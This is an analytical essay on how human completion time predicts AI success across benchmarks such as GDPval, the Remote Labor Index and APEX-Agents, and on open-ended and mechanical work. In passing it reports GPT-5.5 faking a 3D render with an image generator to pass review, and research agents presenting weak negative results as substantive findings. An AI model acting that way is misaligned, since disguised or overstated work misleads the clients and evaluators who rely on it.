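OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based each task on something they had produced at work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and reported how long it takes. Reviewers from the same occupation checked these times, but nobody timed the work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the median is five hours. The paper gives their mean as 9.5 hours in one place and 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in another. Experts score an AI by comparing its version with the professional's without being told which is which, and the AI succeeds if they consider its version at least as good. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 47.6% of the time.

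*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer and more varied projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a data company, bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, music and web games. The freelancers reported their own hours, which are available for 84% of the projects. The median is 11.5 hours and the mean is 28.9, and the longest project took 450. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, using the freelancer's version as a reference.

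When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of its projects. The index now lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, built a benchmark of shorter tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes its 480 tasks, which are set in simulated projects, each with email, chat, spreadsheets and an average of 166 files. One task is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from a valuation model and its annual accounts. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated an average of 1.82 hours per task. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch to check the estimates, a test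 that neither of the other two benchmarks had. They took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70 for the same tasks, so the estimates were about 24% too long. The paper reports 33% because it compares the measured time with the average estimate for all 480 tasks.

An AI model grades each APEX-Agents attempt against one to ten criteria, and the attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 24% of the time. The table also gives results for GPT-5, which all three research teams tested.

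| Benchmark | Human time | Source of the times | Standard for success | GPT-5 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Median 5 hours | Professionals' reports, checked by reviewers | At least as good as the professional's version | 39% | 47.6% (autumn 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours | Freelancers' reports of their own projects | Acceptable to a reasonable client | 1.7% | 15.8% (2026) |
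| APEX-Agents | Mean 1.8 hours | Task writers' estimates, checked on 96 tasks | Every criterion met | 18.3% | 24.0% (January 2026) |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores come from the papers that introduced those benchmarks, so they predate the models of mid-2026. Scores also depend on the test setup. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools AI agents use, says its APEX-Agents scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning effort and newer software.

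Human time does not correctly rank the benchmarks by difficulty for GPT-5, which did better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, whose tasks are much shorter. GPT-5 did worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, as the longer human times would predict, but the gap is far larger than expected. If its odds of success fell by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of human time, as on METR's software tasks, its score of 39% on GDPval, at five hours, would become 24% on the Remote Labor Index, at 11.5 hours, but it scored 1.7%.

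### AI success by human hours

Patwardhan and colleagues report that on GDPval, models win most often on tasks of up to two hours, and that their win rates "decline steadily" as human completion time increases. They show the decline in a chart but do not fit a slope. Part of the decline may arise because models are compared with professionals' work, and a document that took a professional three days may be harder to match than one that took an hour.

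On the Remote Labor Index, models' pass rates do not decline as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* groups projects by the hours they took the freelancer and describes the pass rates as "flat to slightly rising". It concludes that a time horizon fits the data poorly, and it continues to report the overall pass rate instead. Models still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finish other work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art or coding.

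This result rests on few successes. Fable 5 completed about 38 projects, Opus 4.8 20 and GPT-5.5 15. But the projects vary widely in length, with the middle 80% taking from about 2 to 65 hours if the times follow the log-normal distribution that the Center for AI Safety describes. If Fable 5's success rate were flat over that range, the 95% interval for the factor by which its odds of success change with each doubling of project length would be roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which is narrow enough to rule out a slope as steep as the one for software.

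Errors in the freelancers' hours would flatten the curve, but probably not by enough. Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of a project's price and its completion time. If the errors in price and time are unrelated, at least 62% (0.785²) of the variation in the reported times must reflect real differences between projects. Random error would then shrink a software-like factor of 1.8 to no less than about 1.4. But the errors may be related, because a freelancer who calculated the price from a mistaken number of hours would make the same error in both.

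Mixing different kinds of work could also hide a decline in success rate within each kind. Suppose AI succeeds on 40% of five-hour projects of one kind and 5% of another, and the odds of success for both fall by a factor of 1.8 each time project length doubles. At 20 hours the rates would be 17% and 1.6%. For the overall rate to stay at 12%, the easier kind would have to make up a fifth of the five-hour projects but two thirds of the 20-hour ones. A shift that large seems unlikely. Mertens and colleagues also found that the curve became flatter, not steeper, when they compared tasks only within the same occupation.

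Vidgen and colleagues report results by profession but not by human hours. Task writers estimated an average of 1.36 hours for the banking tasks, 1.69 for consulting and 2.40 for law. The success rates, averaged over the eight models, are 18%, 12% and 17%. At a factor of 1.8 per doubling of human time, banking's 18% would imply about 12% in law, rather than the reported 17%. Three averages spanning less than one doubling can't establish a slope, but these show no sign of one.

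Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in difficulty for AI. GPT-5.2 attempted every APEX-Agents task eight times and passed 23% of the time overall. It failed all eight attempts on 60% of the tasks and passed all eight on 11%. If its chance of passing had been 23% on every task, it would have failed all eight attempts on only about 12% of them. Most of the tasks take people an hour or two, so differences in length probably explain little of this variation.

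### Why similar hours give different results

AI does much better on METR's software tasks than on the professional tasks of similar length in APEX-Agents. GPT-5's time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks implies a success rate of about 55% on software tasks that take humans 1.8 hours, three times its score on APEX-Agents.

File formats and visual work explain much of the low success rate on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues recorded why evaluators rejected AI work. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed appearance between views. Some had more than one fault. One agent produced an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Most of the successes were in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which require little handling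 of complicated visual files.

Many of these failures happen because an agent cannot check its own work. Mazeika and colleagues say this is a particular problem in architecture and game development, where checking the work means looking at it or playing it. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a remedy on GDPval by instructing GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them, along with other checks. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

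The 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index gave the models over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise the work. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results. The models had also improved since 2025, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the tools.

The need to produce files explains little of the low scores on APEX-Agents, where 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written message. The three best models scored five to seven percentage points lower on the 58 tasks that required a file, but excluding those tasks would raise Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 24.0% to about 24.6%.

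The need to find the right information is a better explanation for APEX-Agents. A GDPval task comes with detailed instructions and an average of about two reference files, while in an APEX-Agents task the agent has to search a project's files and messages. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model developer's report, contrasts GDPval's emphasis on the quality of the finished product with the "sustained execution" that APEX-Agents requires. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect directly by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts. A person who already knows the project would lose little time to such gaps, so a task with the same reported hours can be much harder for an AI without that knowledge.

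Strict grading accounts for part of the low APEX-Agents scores. GPT-5 met all of a task's criteria in only 18% of attempts, but it met 33% of the criteria on average, so partial credit for each criterion would raise its score from 18% to 33%. Most of its failures were not near misses, since it met no criteria at all in 47% of attempts.

The standard matters more on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, and they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They rated the rest either acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, or better than it. If the deliverables that won were also usable, about 82% of GPT-5's work was fit for use, although only 39% matched a professional's. A horizon would therefore depend heavily on the standard chosen, as in the MIT FutureTech survey.

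Strictness cannot explain why GPT-5 did so much worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. Remote Labor Index evaluators accept work slightly worse than the freelancer's if a reasonable client would take it. They could still have missed good work, since they spent an average of only 11 minutes per project, compared with more than an hour on GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues cite 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Their audit is more convincing. They rechecked every accepted deliverable and 50 rejected ones, and found no good work among the 50. At 95% confidence, evaluators were wrong about at most 5.8% of the deliverables they rejected, which would raise the best score at launch from 2.5% to at most about 8%.

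Using AI graders could create false differences between benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on older models, but it was too lenient on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while humans accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5 made one bathroom design look convincing by faking the render with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Vidgen and colleagues' AI judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of criteria, but they checked it on outputs from early-2026 models. It may remain accurate because its narrow criteria are easier to grade than a 3D model, but the test would need repeating for newer models.

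The choice of tasks also affects the scores. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could test them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then revise them. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Both choices make a benchmark harder for AI than ordinary work of the same length. If selection alone explained why GPT-5 scored lower on APEX-Agents than on METR's tasks, the experts would have had to discard about 82% of the tasks it could do. That seems too high, so missing context and strict grading probably explain some of the gap.

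Discarding the same share of solvable tasks at every length would lower the success curve without changing the odds factor. For example, discarding half of them halves the odds of success on both one-hour and eight-hour tasks. The slope changes only if writers discard a larger share of solvable tasks at some lengths than at others. They may discard a larger share of the short ones, because it takes less work to write and test many short tasks, and this would flatten the curve.

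### Success in records of Claude use

In everyday use, people select tasks in the opposite direction, because they tend to bring AI the work they expect it to do well. In January, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, published an Economic Index report on conversations from November 2025. The data cover Claude.ai, which people use directly, and the API, which businesses use to send requests to the model from their own software. Claude read the anonymised transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each one, including whether the task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it alone.

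Claude's success rate fell as the estimated human time rose. For the sample, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main model, Anthropic calculates that success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. It puts the same model's 50% horizon on METR's tasks at two hours. Human time therefore predicts success to some extent in ordinary use, but the task length at which success falls to 50% is more than nine times as long on Claude.ai as on METR's tasks.

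Anthropic also fitted a straight line instead of a logistic curve like METR's. Each point on Anthropic's chart averages many conversations for one O*NET task, such as modifying software to correct errors. The line therefore shows whether Claude does worse at kinds of work that take people longer, but not whether it does worse at longer jobs within one kind of work.

Anthropic names user selection as one reason for the longer horizons. If users leave out a share *d* of the tasks that Claude would fail, and bring all the tasks it would complete, the odds of success rise by a factor of

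1 / (1 − d)

With METR's average slope, users would need to leave out about 38% of the failing tasks to raise a two-hour horizon to 3.5 hours. Raising it to 19 hours would mean leaving out about 85%, so users would have to predict Claude's failures very well. But if the odds of success in ordinary work fall by a factor of only 1.2 each time task length doubles, leaving out 45% would be enough to reach 19 hours.

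Selection also depends on which tasks people keep giving Claude. Businesses are likely to automate the tasks that Claude completes reliably, and Anthropic expects tasks to move from Claude.ai to the API as Claude completes them more reliably. People may stop using Claude for a kind of task after their first attempt fails, so later records would contain fewer failures even if the model had not changed.

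Users on Claude.ai can also split a task into parts and correct Claude along the way. Suppose Claude, working alone, succeeds on 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, as METR's average slope implies for a two-hour horizon. A user divides an eight-hour task into eight one-hour parts, checks each result and allows up to three attempts at each part. If the attempts are independent, each part succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task 69% of the time. Models often fail the same way twice, so the gain would be smaller unless the user's corrections help. A high success rate in such records therefore reflects the user's planning and error-checking as well as the model's ability.

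The difference between Claude.ai and the API fits this explanation. Anthropic classifies 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, in which the user learns, refines the work or gets feedback, while software using the API mostly delegates whole tasks. Claude judged success and estimated human times on both, so a general bias in its judgement probably doesn't explain why one figure is more than five times the other. The kinds of work also differ, with computer and mathematical tasks making up 46% of API traffic and 34% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic describes the API tasks as typically more challenging.

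Claude's verdicts are a weaker basis for the comparison with METR. METR's programs check whether the finished work passes, whereas Claude judges only from the transcript, which may not show whether a report satisfied the client. If Claude counted one in five failures as successes, a true horizon of two hours would appear as 3.6 hours at METR's average slope, enough to explain the API figure without any selection. To explain the 19 hours on Claude.ai, it would have to miscount more than four in ten failures. Anthropic checked its measures against outside benchmarks and describes them as "directionally accurate", which supports the direction of the trend more than the exact horizon. Its estimates of human time are as uncertain as other estimates by language models.

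Anthropic's figures are useful for estimating how often people succeed with Claude on the tasks they bring to it, but much less useful for judging whether Claude could do a 19-hour task that wasn't chosen to suit its strengths. The records leave out tasks that people never tried because they expected Claude to fail, and a test of whether human time predicts failure needs those tasks most.

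## Writing, design and analysis with no fixed endpoint

The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index could stop when a client accepted their work. Essayists and analysts often have no objective point at which their work is finished, so they decide for themselves when to stop. A critic asked for an essay on a novel can spend two hours or two weeks on it, and either essay fulfils the request.

If one person spends two hours on an essay and another spends two working weeks on the same request, a success curve treats these as two different tasks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 5.3 doublings from two hours. On a curve with METR's average slope, an AI that succeeds half the time at two hours succeeds only 4% of the time at 80 hours. But the AI reads the same request and writes the same essay in both cases, so the 4% figure would be right only if readers held it to the standard of a two-week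 essay. A human time for open-ended work therefore means little without the quality that people reached in that time.

### Why people stop when they do

People stop because of a deadline, a budget or their own standard, and any of these can change while the brief stays the same. A busy firm can hire more staff, hold more stock or make customers wait, and the operations management paper *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* adds that service and professional firms can also let quality vary. In its model, adding capacity can increase congestion, presumably because workers with time to spare spend longer on each job. The same brief may therefore take longer in a quiet month than in a busy one.

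Wang, Policella and colleagues list journalism, financial analysis and software development among the fields where a task's value increases with the time spent on it. METR's software tasks mostly have a fixed endpoint because a program checks whether the work passes.

When a task has a deadline, the organiser chooses the time. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, a study for the American graduate admissions exam, about 300 prospective students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. Scores were significantly better with 60 minutes. Students who described themselves as slow writers gained no more from the extra time than the others did.

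The cost of mistakes also affects how long people work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking a draft as a search. The chance that an existing error is still undetected after V minutes is exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. This chance never reaches zero, so the checker must choose when to stop. The best time to stop is

V = κ · ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

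Here q is the chance that the draft contains an error, c is the number of minutes lost later if an error goes undetected, and R is the number of minutes needed to repair one. If q is below q₀, checking isn't worth the time. Suppose q is 10%, κ is five minutes and R is ten minutes. The checker should then spend about 12 minutes on the draft if c is 600 minutes, and none if c is 60 minutes. Lijo applies the model to AI drafts, but the reasoning also works for drafts by people.

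People also misjudge whether more work would be useful. Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, asked 24 students to spend ten minutes thinking of original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. The students produced 21.8 ideas on average and expected to produce 9.8 more in another ten minutes. They produced 15.0 more, and outside raters judged the later ideas slightly more original (1.88 against 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 3). Lucas and Nordgren argue that creative thinking feels difficult, which people mistake for a sign that few ideas remain. Someone who stops when ideas seem to run out may therefore stop too early. But the sessions lasted only 20 minutes, and according to Kellogg Insight (2016), the results may not apply to work that takes hours, days or weeks.

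### Analysts who reach different answers

Data analysis often lacks a single right answer that would show when the work is done. In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites seven such studies and reports that teams regularly reach conflicting conclusions because each team makes a series of reasonable but different choices.

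One of these studies asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Three data scientists rescored the 29 original reports for *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) and found that 76% concluded that referees do. When AI agents analysed the same question, 86% of their analyses reached that conclusion.

If a benchmark counted an analysis as correct when it agreed with an expert's conclusion, the AI would score higher than the human experts. An AI analysis agrees with a random report from the 29 human ones 69% of the time, while two random human reports agree 62% of the time. A program that always answered yes without using the data would score 76%.

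AI analysts also disagree with each other. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a pilot that repeated a many-analyst study with AI agents. The agents did not converge on one best solution, and the choices that separated them were largely ones that human researchers also make. AI peer review did not remove the differences. The results converged somewhat, but apparently because the agents imitated example papers, not because they evaluated the work. A grader therefore has to judge how well an analysis supports its conclusion, which usually gives a score on a scale instead of a pass or fail.

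### The quality-time curve

Scores of this kind can be related to time directly. The quality-time curve Q(t) is the average quality of the work that qualified people produce when they must stop after t hours. An AI's equivalent human time is the time t* that people need to reach the AI's quality:

Q(t*) = q

Here q is the AI's average score from the same judges. Researchers should assign the times instead of letting people choose, because people tend to take longer on briefs they find harder. Longer times could then be associated with poorer work even if extra time always helps.

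Suppose judges score reports from 0 to 100 without knowing who wrote them. Human reports average 50 after one hour, 62 after four hours and 70 after 16 hours. The AI's reports average 66, halfway between the four-hour and 16-hour scores. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of time between those points, the equivalent human time is eight hours.

The equivalent time is sensitive to errors in the scores. If the judges' average for the AI were two points higher or lower, the equivalent time would be 11.3 or 5.7 hours. If human quality rose by only one point per doubling of time, the same two-point error would change the equivalent time by a factor of four in either direction.

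The curve also shows that a task's length depends on the pass mark. Suppose the scores of individual AI reports are normally distributed with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of eight points.

| Pass mark | Time at which people's average reaches it | Share of AI reports that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 4 hours | 69% |
| 66 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 70 | 16 hours | 31% |

The AI's odds of success fall by a factor of 2.2 for each doubling of human time from row to row, a steeper fall than on METR's software tasks. Every row has the same brief and the same AI reports, so human time predicts failure only because a higher standard takes people longer to reach and is harder for the AI to meet.

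Most researchers record one human time for each brief and choose the pass mark separately. If the recorded time stays at eight hours while the pass mark rises from 62 to 70, the AI's horizon would fall from about 20 hours to about three, assuming METR's average slope. The MIT FutureTech survey's horizon shrank under stricter standards for the same reason.

Measuring a quality-time curve requires many paid hours of work, so some researchers ask people to estimate equivalent human time instead. *Kosmos* (2025), a paper on an AI system for scientific research, includes a questionnaire for laboratories that received the system's reports. Laboratories estimate how much calendar time they would have needed to produce similar findings without AI, and how many full-time staff would have worked on them. Six weeks with one and a half staff, for example, is nine person-weeks. The estimates may be too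 short if findings look easier once someone has read them, or too long if a laboratory counts weeks spent waiting.

### Outputs with no equivalent human time

If people can't match an AI's score however long they work, no equivalent human time exists. Something close to this happens in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

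Later, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which left them 4.1 points behind the AI. If each further doubling of preparation added one point, they would need about 270 hours to catch up. At the top of the interval they would need about 50 hours, and at the bottom they would never catch up.

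The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. More preparation would not let a person write at the AI's speed, so it may never close the gap.

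An equivalent human time can also mislead if the AI's work has flaws that people's work does not. Suppose an AI report scores 70 for prose and 40 for the accuracy of its figures on the scale above. The average of 55 corresponds to about 1.8 human hours, but a person who stopped after 1.8 hours would be unlikely to hand in such polished prose with such inaccurate figures. Separate equivalent times for prose and accuracy would describe the report better.

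AI research papers show a similar mixture. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that agents could do all the engineering for a research project without help. But the agents rejected hypotheses using small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. A researcher who could do the same engineering would probably know that this evidence was too weak to publish.

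### Equal time budgets

Kirgis and colleagues describe RE-Bench, the source of the research-engineering problems in METR's suite, as designed to compare agents and human experts under time limits. It does not measure how long people take to finish. A program scores the results, so nobody has to decide when the work is finished.

Whether agents or humans do better can depend on the time budget. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents of 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks with short time budgets and worse with long ones. The example curve shows how this can happen. An agent that scores 62 after one hour has done the equivalent of four hours of human work. If it scores only 66 after 16 hours, it has done the equivalent of eight, half the time it took. This reversal was found in older agents, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded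 on most of the RE-Bench problems that METR used.

Agents also have to decide when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. Both runs ended with less than half the credits spent, although none of the AI reviews the agents obtained had recommended acceptance. The original authors rated the results two and one out of six. A GPT-5.6 Sol run on one of the questions had similar problems. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so their ratings don't show how long people would need to produce work like the agents'. Researchers with only six days might also have written papers that the original authors would reject.

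Whether an AI benefits from extra time can depend on whether the agent or the researchers decide how long it runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems from 15 scientific papers. For the same agent, running longer had no meaningful link with the share of grading criteria that its work met, but the agents may have run longer on the harder problems, which would hide any benefit. *AutoDataBench* (2026) set a time limit, and when it was raised from 45 to 180 minutes, the score of an agent running Kimi K3 rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model, and the extra time let it test drafts on that model and adjust them. An essayist has no comparable test, so the result may not carry over to writing.

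Outside engineering, few studies give people and AI the same time limit. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data-science contest with 29 human teams. The organisers later tested AI systems working alone and estimated where they would have ranked among the teams. The teams could use AI tools themselves, and the contest limited calendar time but not hours worked. The ranking therefore compares AI with people who could use AI, and it does not show how the quality of unaided people's work changes with the time they spend.

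In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social-science results. Teams without AI succeeded 57 percentage points more often than teams that only guided an AI, and found more major errors than teams that worked with AI assistance. The study shows a gap in quality, but because it did not vary how long teams worked, it does not show how long people would need to match the AI's work. The gap may be smaller now, because the experiment used older models.

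### Blind comparisons and the choice of judge

Blind comparisons of AI and professional work usually include only one human version of each piece. Patwardhan and colleagues had three graders compare each GDPval output with the professional's. GPT-5's success rate of 39% suggests that its typical work was worth less time than the professional had spent, but it doesn't show how much less. Blind scores for professionals who had to stop after an hour or two would help measure the difference.

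*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models from 2024 with 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing master's programmes. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

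The trained writers, who also served as judges, chose the AI passage for its quality about 27% of the time, and general readers with a college education chose it about 57% of the time. The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are the squares of the ordinary odds because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on each author's complete works, the writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers chose it 70% of the time.

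The AI's equivalent human time therefore depends on who judges the work. For the models without extra training, it is shorter than the time the writers spent if trained writers are the judges, but general readers' judgements give no equivalent time, because the models beat people who could work for as long as they liked. However, a fixed fee gives writers a reason to stop before their work stops improving, so the passages may not show their best work.

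The AI writing also had some kinds of faults that the human writing did not. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages by models without extra training and none of the human ones. It flagged only 3% of the passages by models with the extra training. The trained writers disliked text that the software could detect partly because of its clichés.

The way researchers combine judgements also changes the result. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same contest by majority vote among three expert judges. The human passages won 82.7% of the majority votes, compared with about 73% of the individual choices, so the AI's success rate falls from 27% to 17%.

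Disagreement between judges makes a horizon harder to interpret. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the general readers' agreement on quality was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Judges who choose almost at random flatten the success curve, so the estimated horizon could be almost any length.

Ratings can also depend on the stage at which judges see the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which judges considered a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, but less feasible. In another study, the AI's advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher.

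Most of the evidence on design is about time saved. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at Figma, a design-software company, with 50 designers and 50 product managers. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with access to Figma's AI tool took about 20% less time. Leaving out people who did not finish could bias that figure, and a designer who finishes sooner may have settled for a rougher prototype. Designers' freedom to stop early may help explain why, in the MIT FutureTech survey, AI success in arts and design jobs fell so little as human completion time increased.

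Disagreement among judges can limit a horizon even when the judges are experts, as academic reviewing shows. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI that wrote papers exactly as good as the accepted human ones would succeed only about half the time. Its 50% horizon would be the time people take to write such a paper, and even the human authors would not reach 80% reliability at that length. Kirgis and colleagues reduced this randomness by asking the original studies' authors to grade the AI's papers, but those authors knew that an AI had written them.

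## Separating mechanical from cognitive time

Unlike open-ended work, a task with a clear endpoint has a definite human time, but the total adds together activities that may differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A person's time on a task has four parts:

T = reading + deciding + executing + waiting

Mechanical time is time spent reading, executing or waiting. Executing means typing, clicking, drawing and routine calculation, and waiting means time lost to slow software or other people. Cognitive time is time spent deciding, which includes understanding the problem, choosing an approach, judging results and finding ideas.

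Suppose a clerk spends eight hours copying about 2,500 records from scanned forms into a database, and an engineer also spends eight hours trying to find out why a payment system fails every few days.

| Part of the time | Copying records (hours) | Finding the fault (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Overlaps with typing | 2.5 |
| Deciding | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Executing | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1.0 |
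| Total | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The formula gives a model with a two-hour horizon and METR's average slope a 23% chance of success on either task, but the reasons for failure would differ. An AI that copies each record with 99.9% accuracy has an 8% chance of copying all of them correctly, and at 99.99% the chance is 78%. Success at copying depends on the error rate and on how many errors the client tolerates, and we can infer little about either from the clerk's seven hours of typing.

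The AI might read all the payment system's logs in minutes and still never think of the fault's actual cause. A second day of copying would involve nothing new for the AI, but a fault that takes an engineer two days to find is probably better hidden than one that takes a day.

### Measuring the parts

*The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell, 1980) gives a way to estimate execution time by adding up standard times for the small actions in a routine computer task. A good typist needs about 0.2 seconds to press a key or mouse button, 1.1 seconds to point at something with the mouse, and 0.4 seconds to move a hand between mouse and keyboard. Each moment of mental preparation takes 1.35 seconds.

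To copy one 40-character record, the clerk moves a hand to the mouse, points at the field, clicks, moves the hand back, prepares, types the record and presses Enter:

0.4 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.35 + (40 × 0.2) + 0.2 = 11.65 seconds

At that speed, eight hours is enough for about 2,470 records. Mental preparation takes 12% of the time, shown in the table as 0.9 hours of deciding.

Card, Moran and Newell found that their predictions were typically off by about 21%. The model assumes a practised user who makes no mistakes and already knows the method, so it leaves out time spent working out what to do. It suits the clerk's work, but it would account for only about half an hour of the engineer's day. Researchers could subtract the predicted execution time from a recorded total, but the remainder would still combine time spent reading, deciding and waiting.

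Think-aloud studies try to separate mechanical from cognitive time. A person describes their thoughts while working, and researchers label each stretch of the recording. Talking can slow people down, and they may fall silent just when a problem becomes difficult. Screen recordings capture every click and delay, but a still screen could mean that the person is reading, thinking or taking a break.

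*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, divides AI agents' work into windows of five steps and sorts the windows into 15 activities. The agents spent 15.5% of the windows working out what was on the screen, 12.8% extracting information, 10.1% executing and 9.8% checking results. Applying the same labels to recordings of people doing the same tasks could show whether the parts that take people longest also occupy the agents most.

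For writing, a program can log the time of every keystroke, and researchers count long pauses as thinking. The cut-off is often two seconds, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose that in an hour a writer pauses 100 times for 12 seconds each and 400 times for 1.5 seconds each. A two-second cut-off gives 20 minutes of thinking and a one-second cut-off gives 30. Neither figure includes thinking done while typing.

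One quick way to estimate how mechanical a task is is to have a person or model rate it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on about 25 features, including a ten-point scale from purely mechanical work to work that needs fundamentally new ideas. It then tested which features made tasks easier or harder for four recent models than human time predicted. This analysis used yes-or-no ratings, and almost none had a clear effect. In the wider set, only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was significant in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of three measures. The author suspects that scaled ratings might have revealed more, and had only spot-checked GPT-5.4's judgements. The result is weak evidence against separating mechanical from cognitive time, but it suggests that a quick rating of how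 much new thinking a task needs may not improve much on human time within software.

### FrontierMath's three ratings

The FrontierMath mathematics benchmark has a similar split. Each problem has three difficulty ratings, which reviewers assess along with the problem's correctness. The background rating runs from 1 (school mathematics) to 5 (research level). The creativity rating is the estimated number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the execution rating is the estimated number of hours the expert would then need to compute the answer, including any programming. Creativity and execution are therefore close to cognitive and mechanical time.

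If cognitive time predicted AI failure, models should do worse on problems with higher creativity ratings. Epoch AI found that creativity ratings did not predict models' scores, but background ratings did. Background ratings measure what a solver must already know, which is part of neither mechanical nor cognitive time, so the finding counts against cognitive time as a measure of difficulty for AI. There seems to be no published result for execution ratings.

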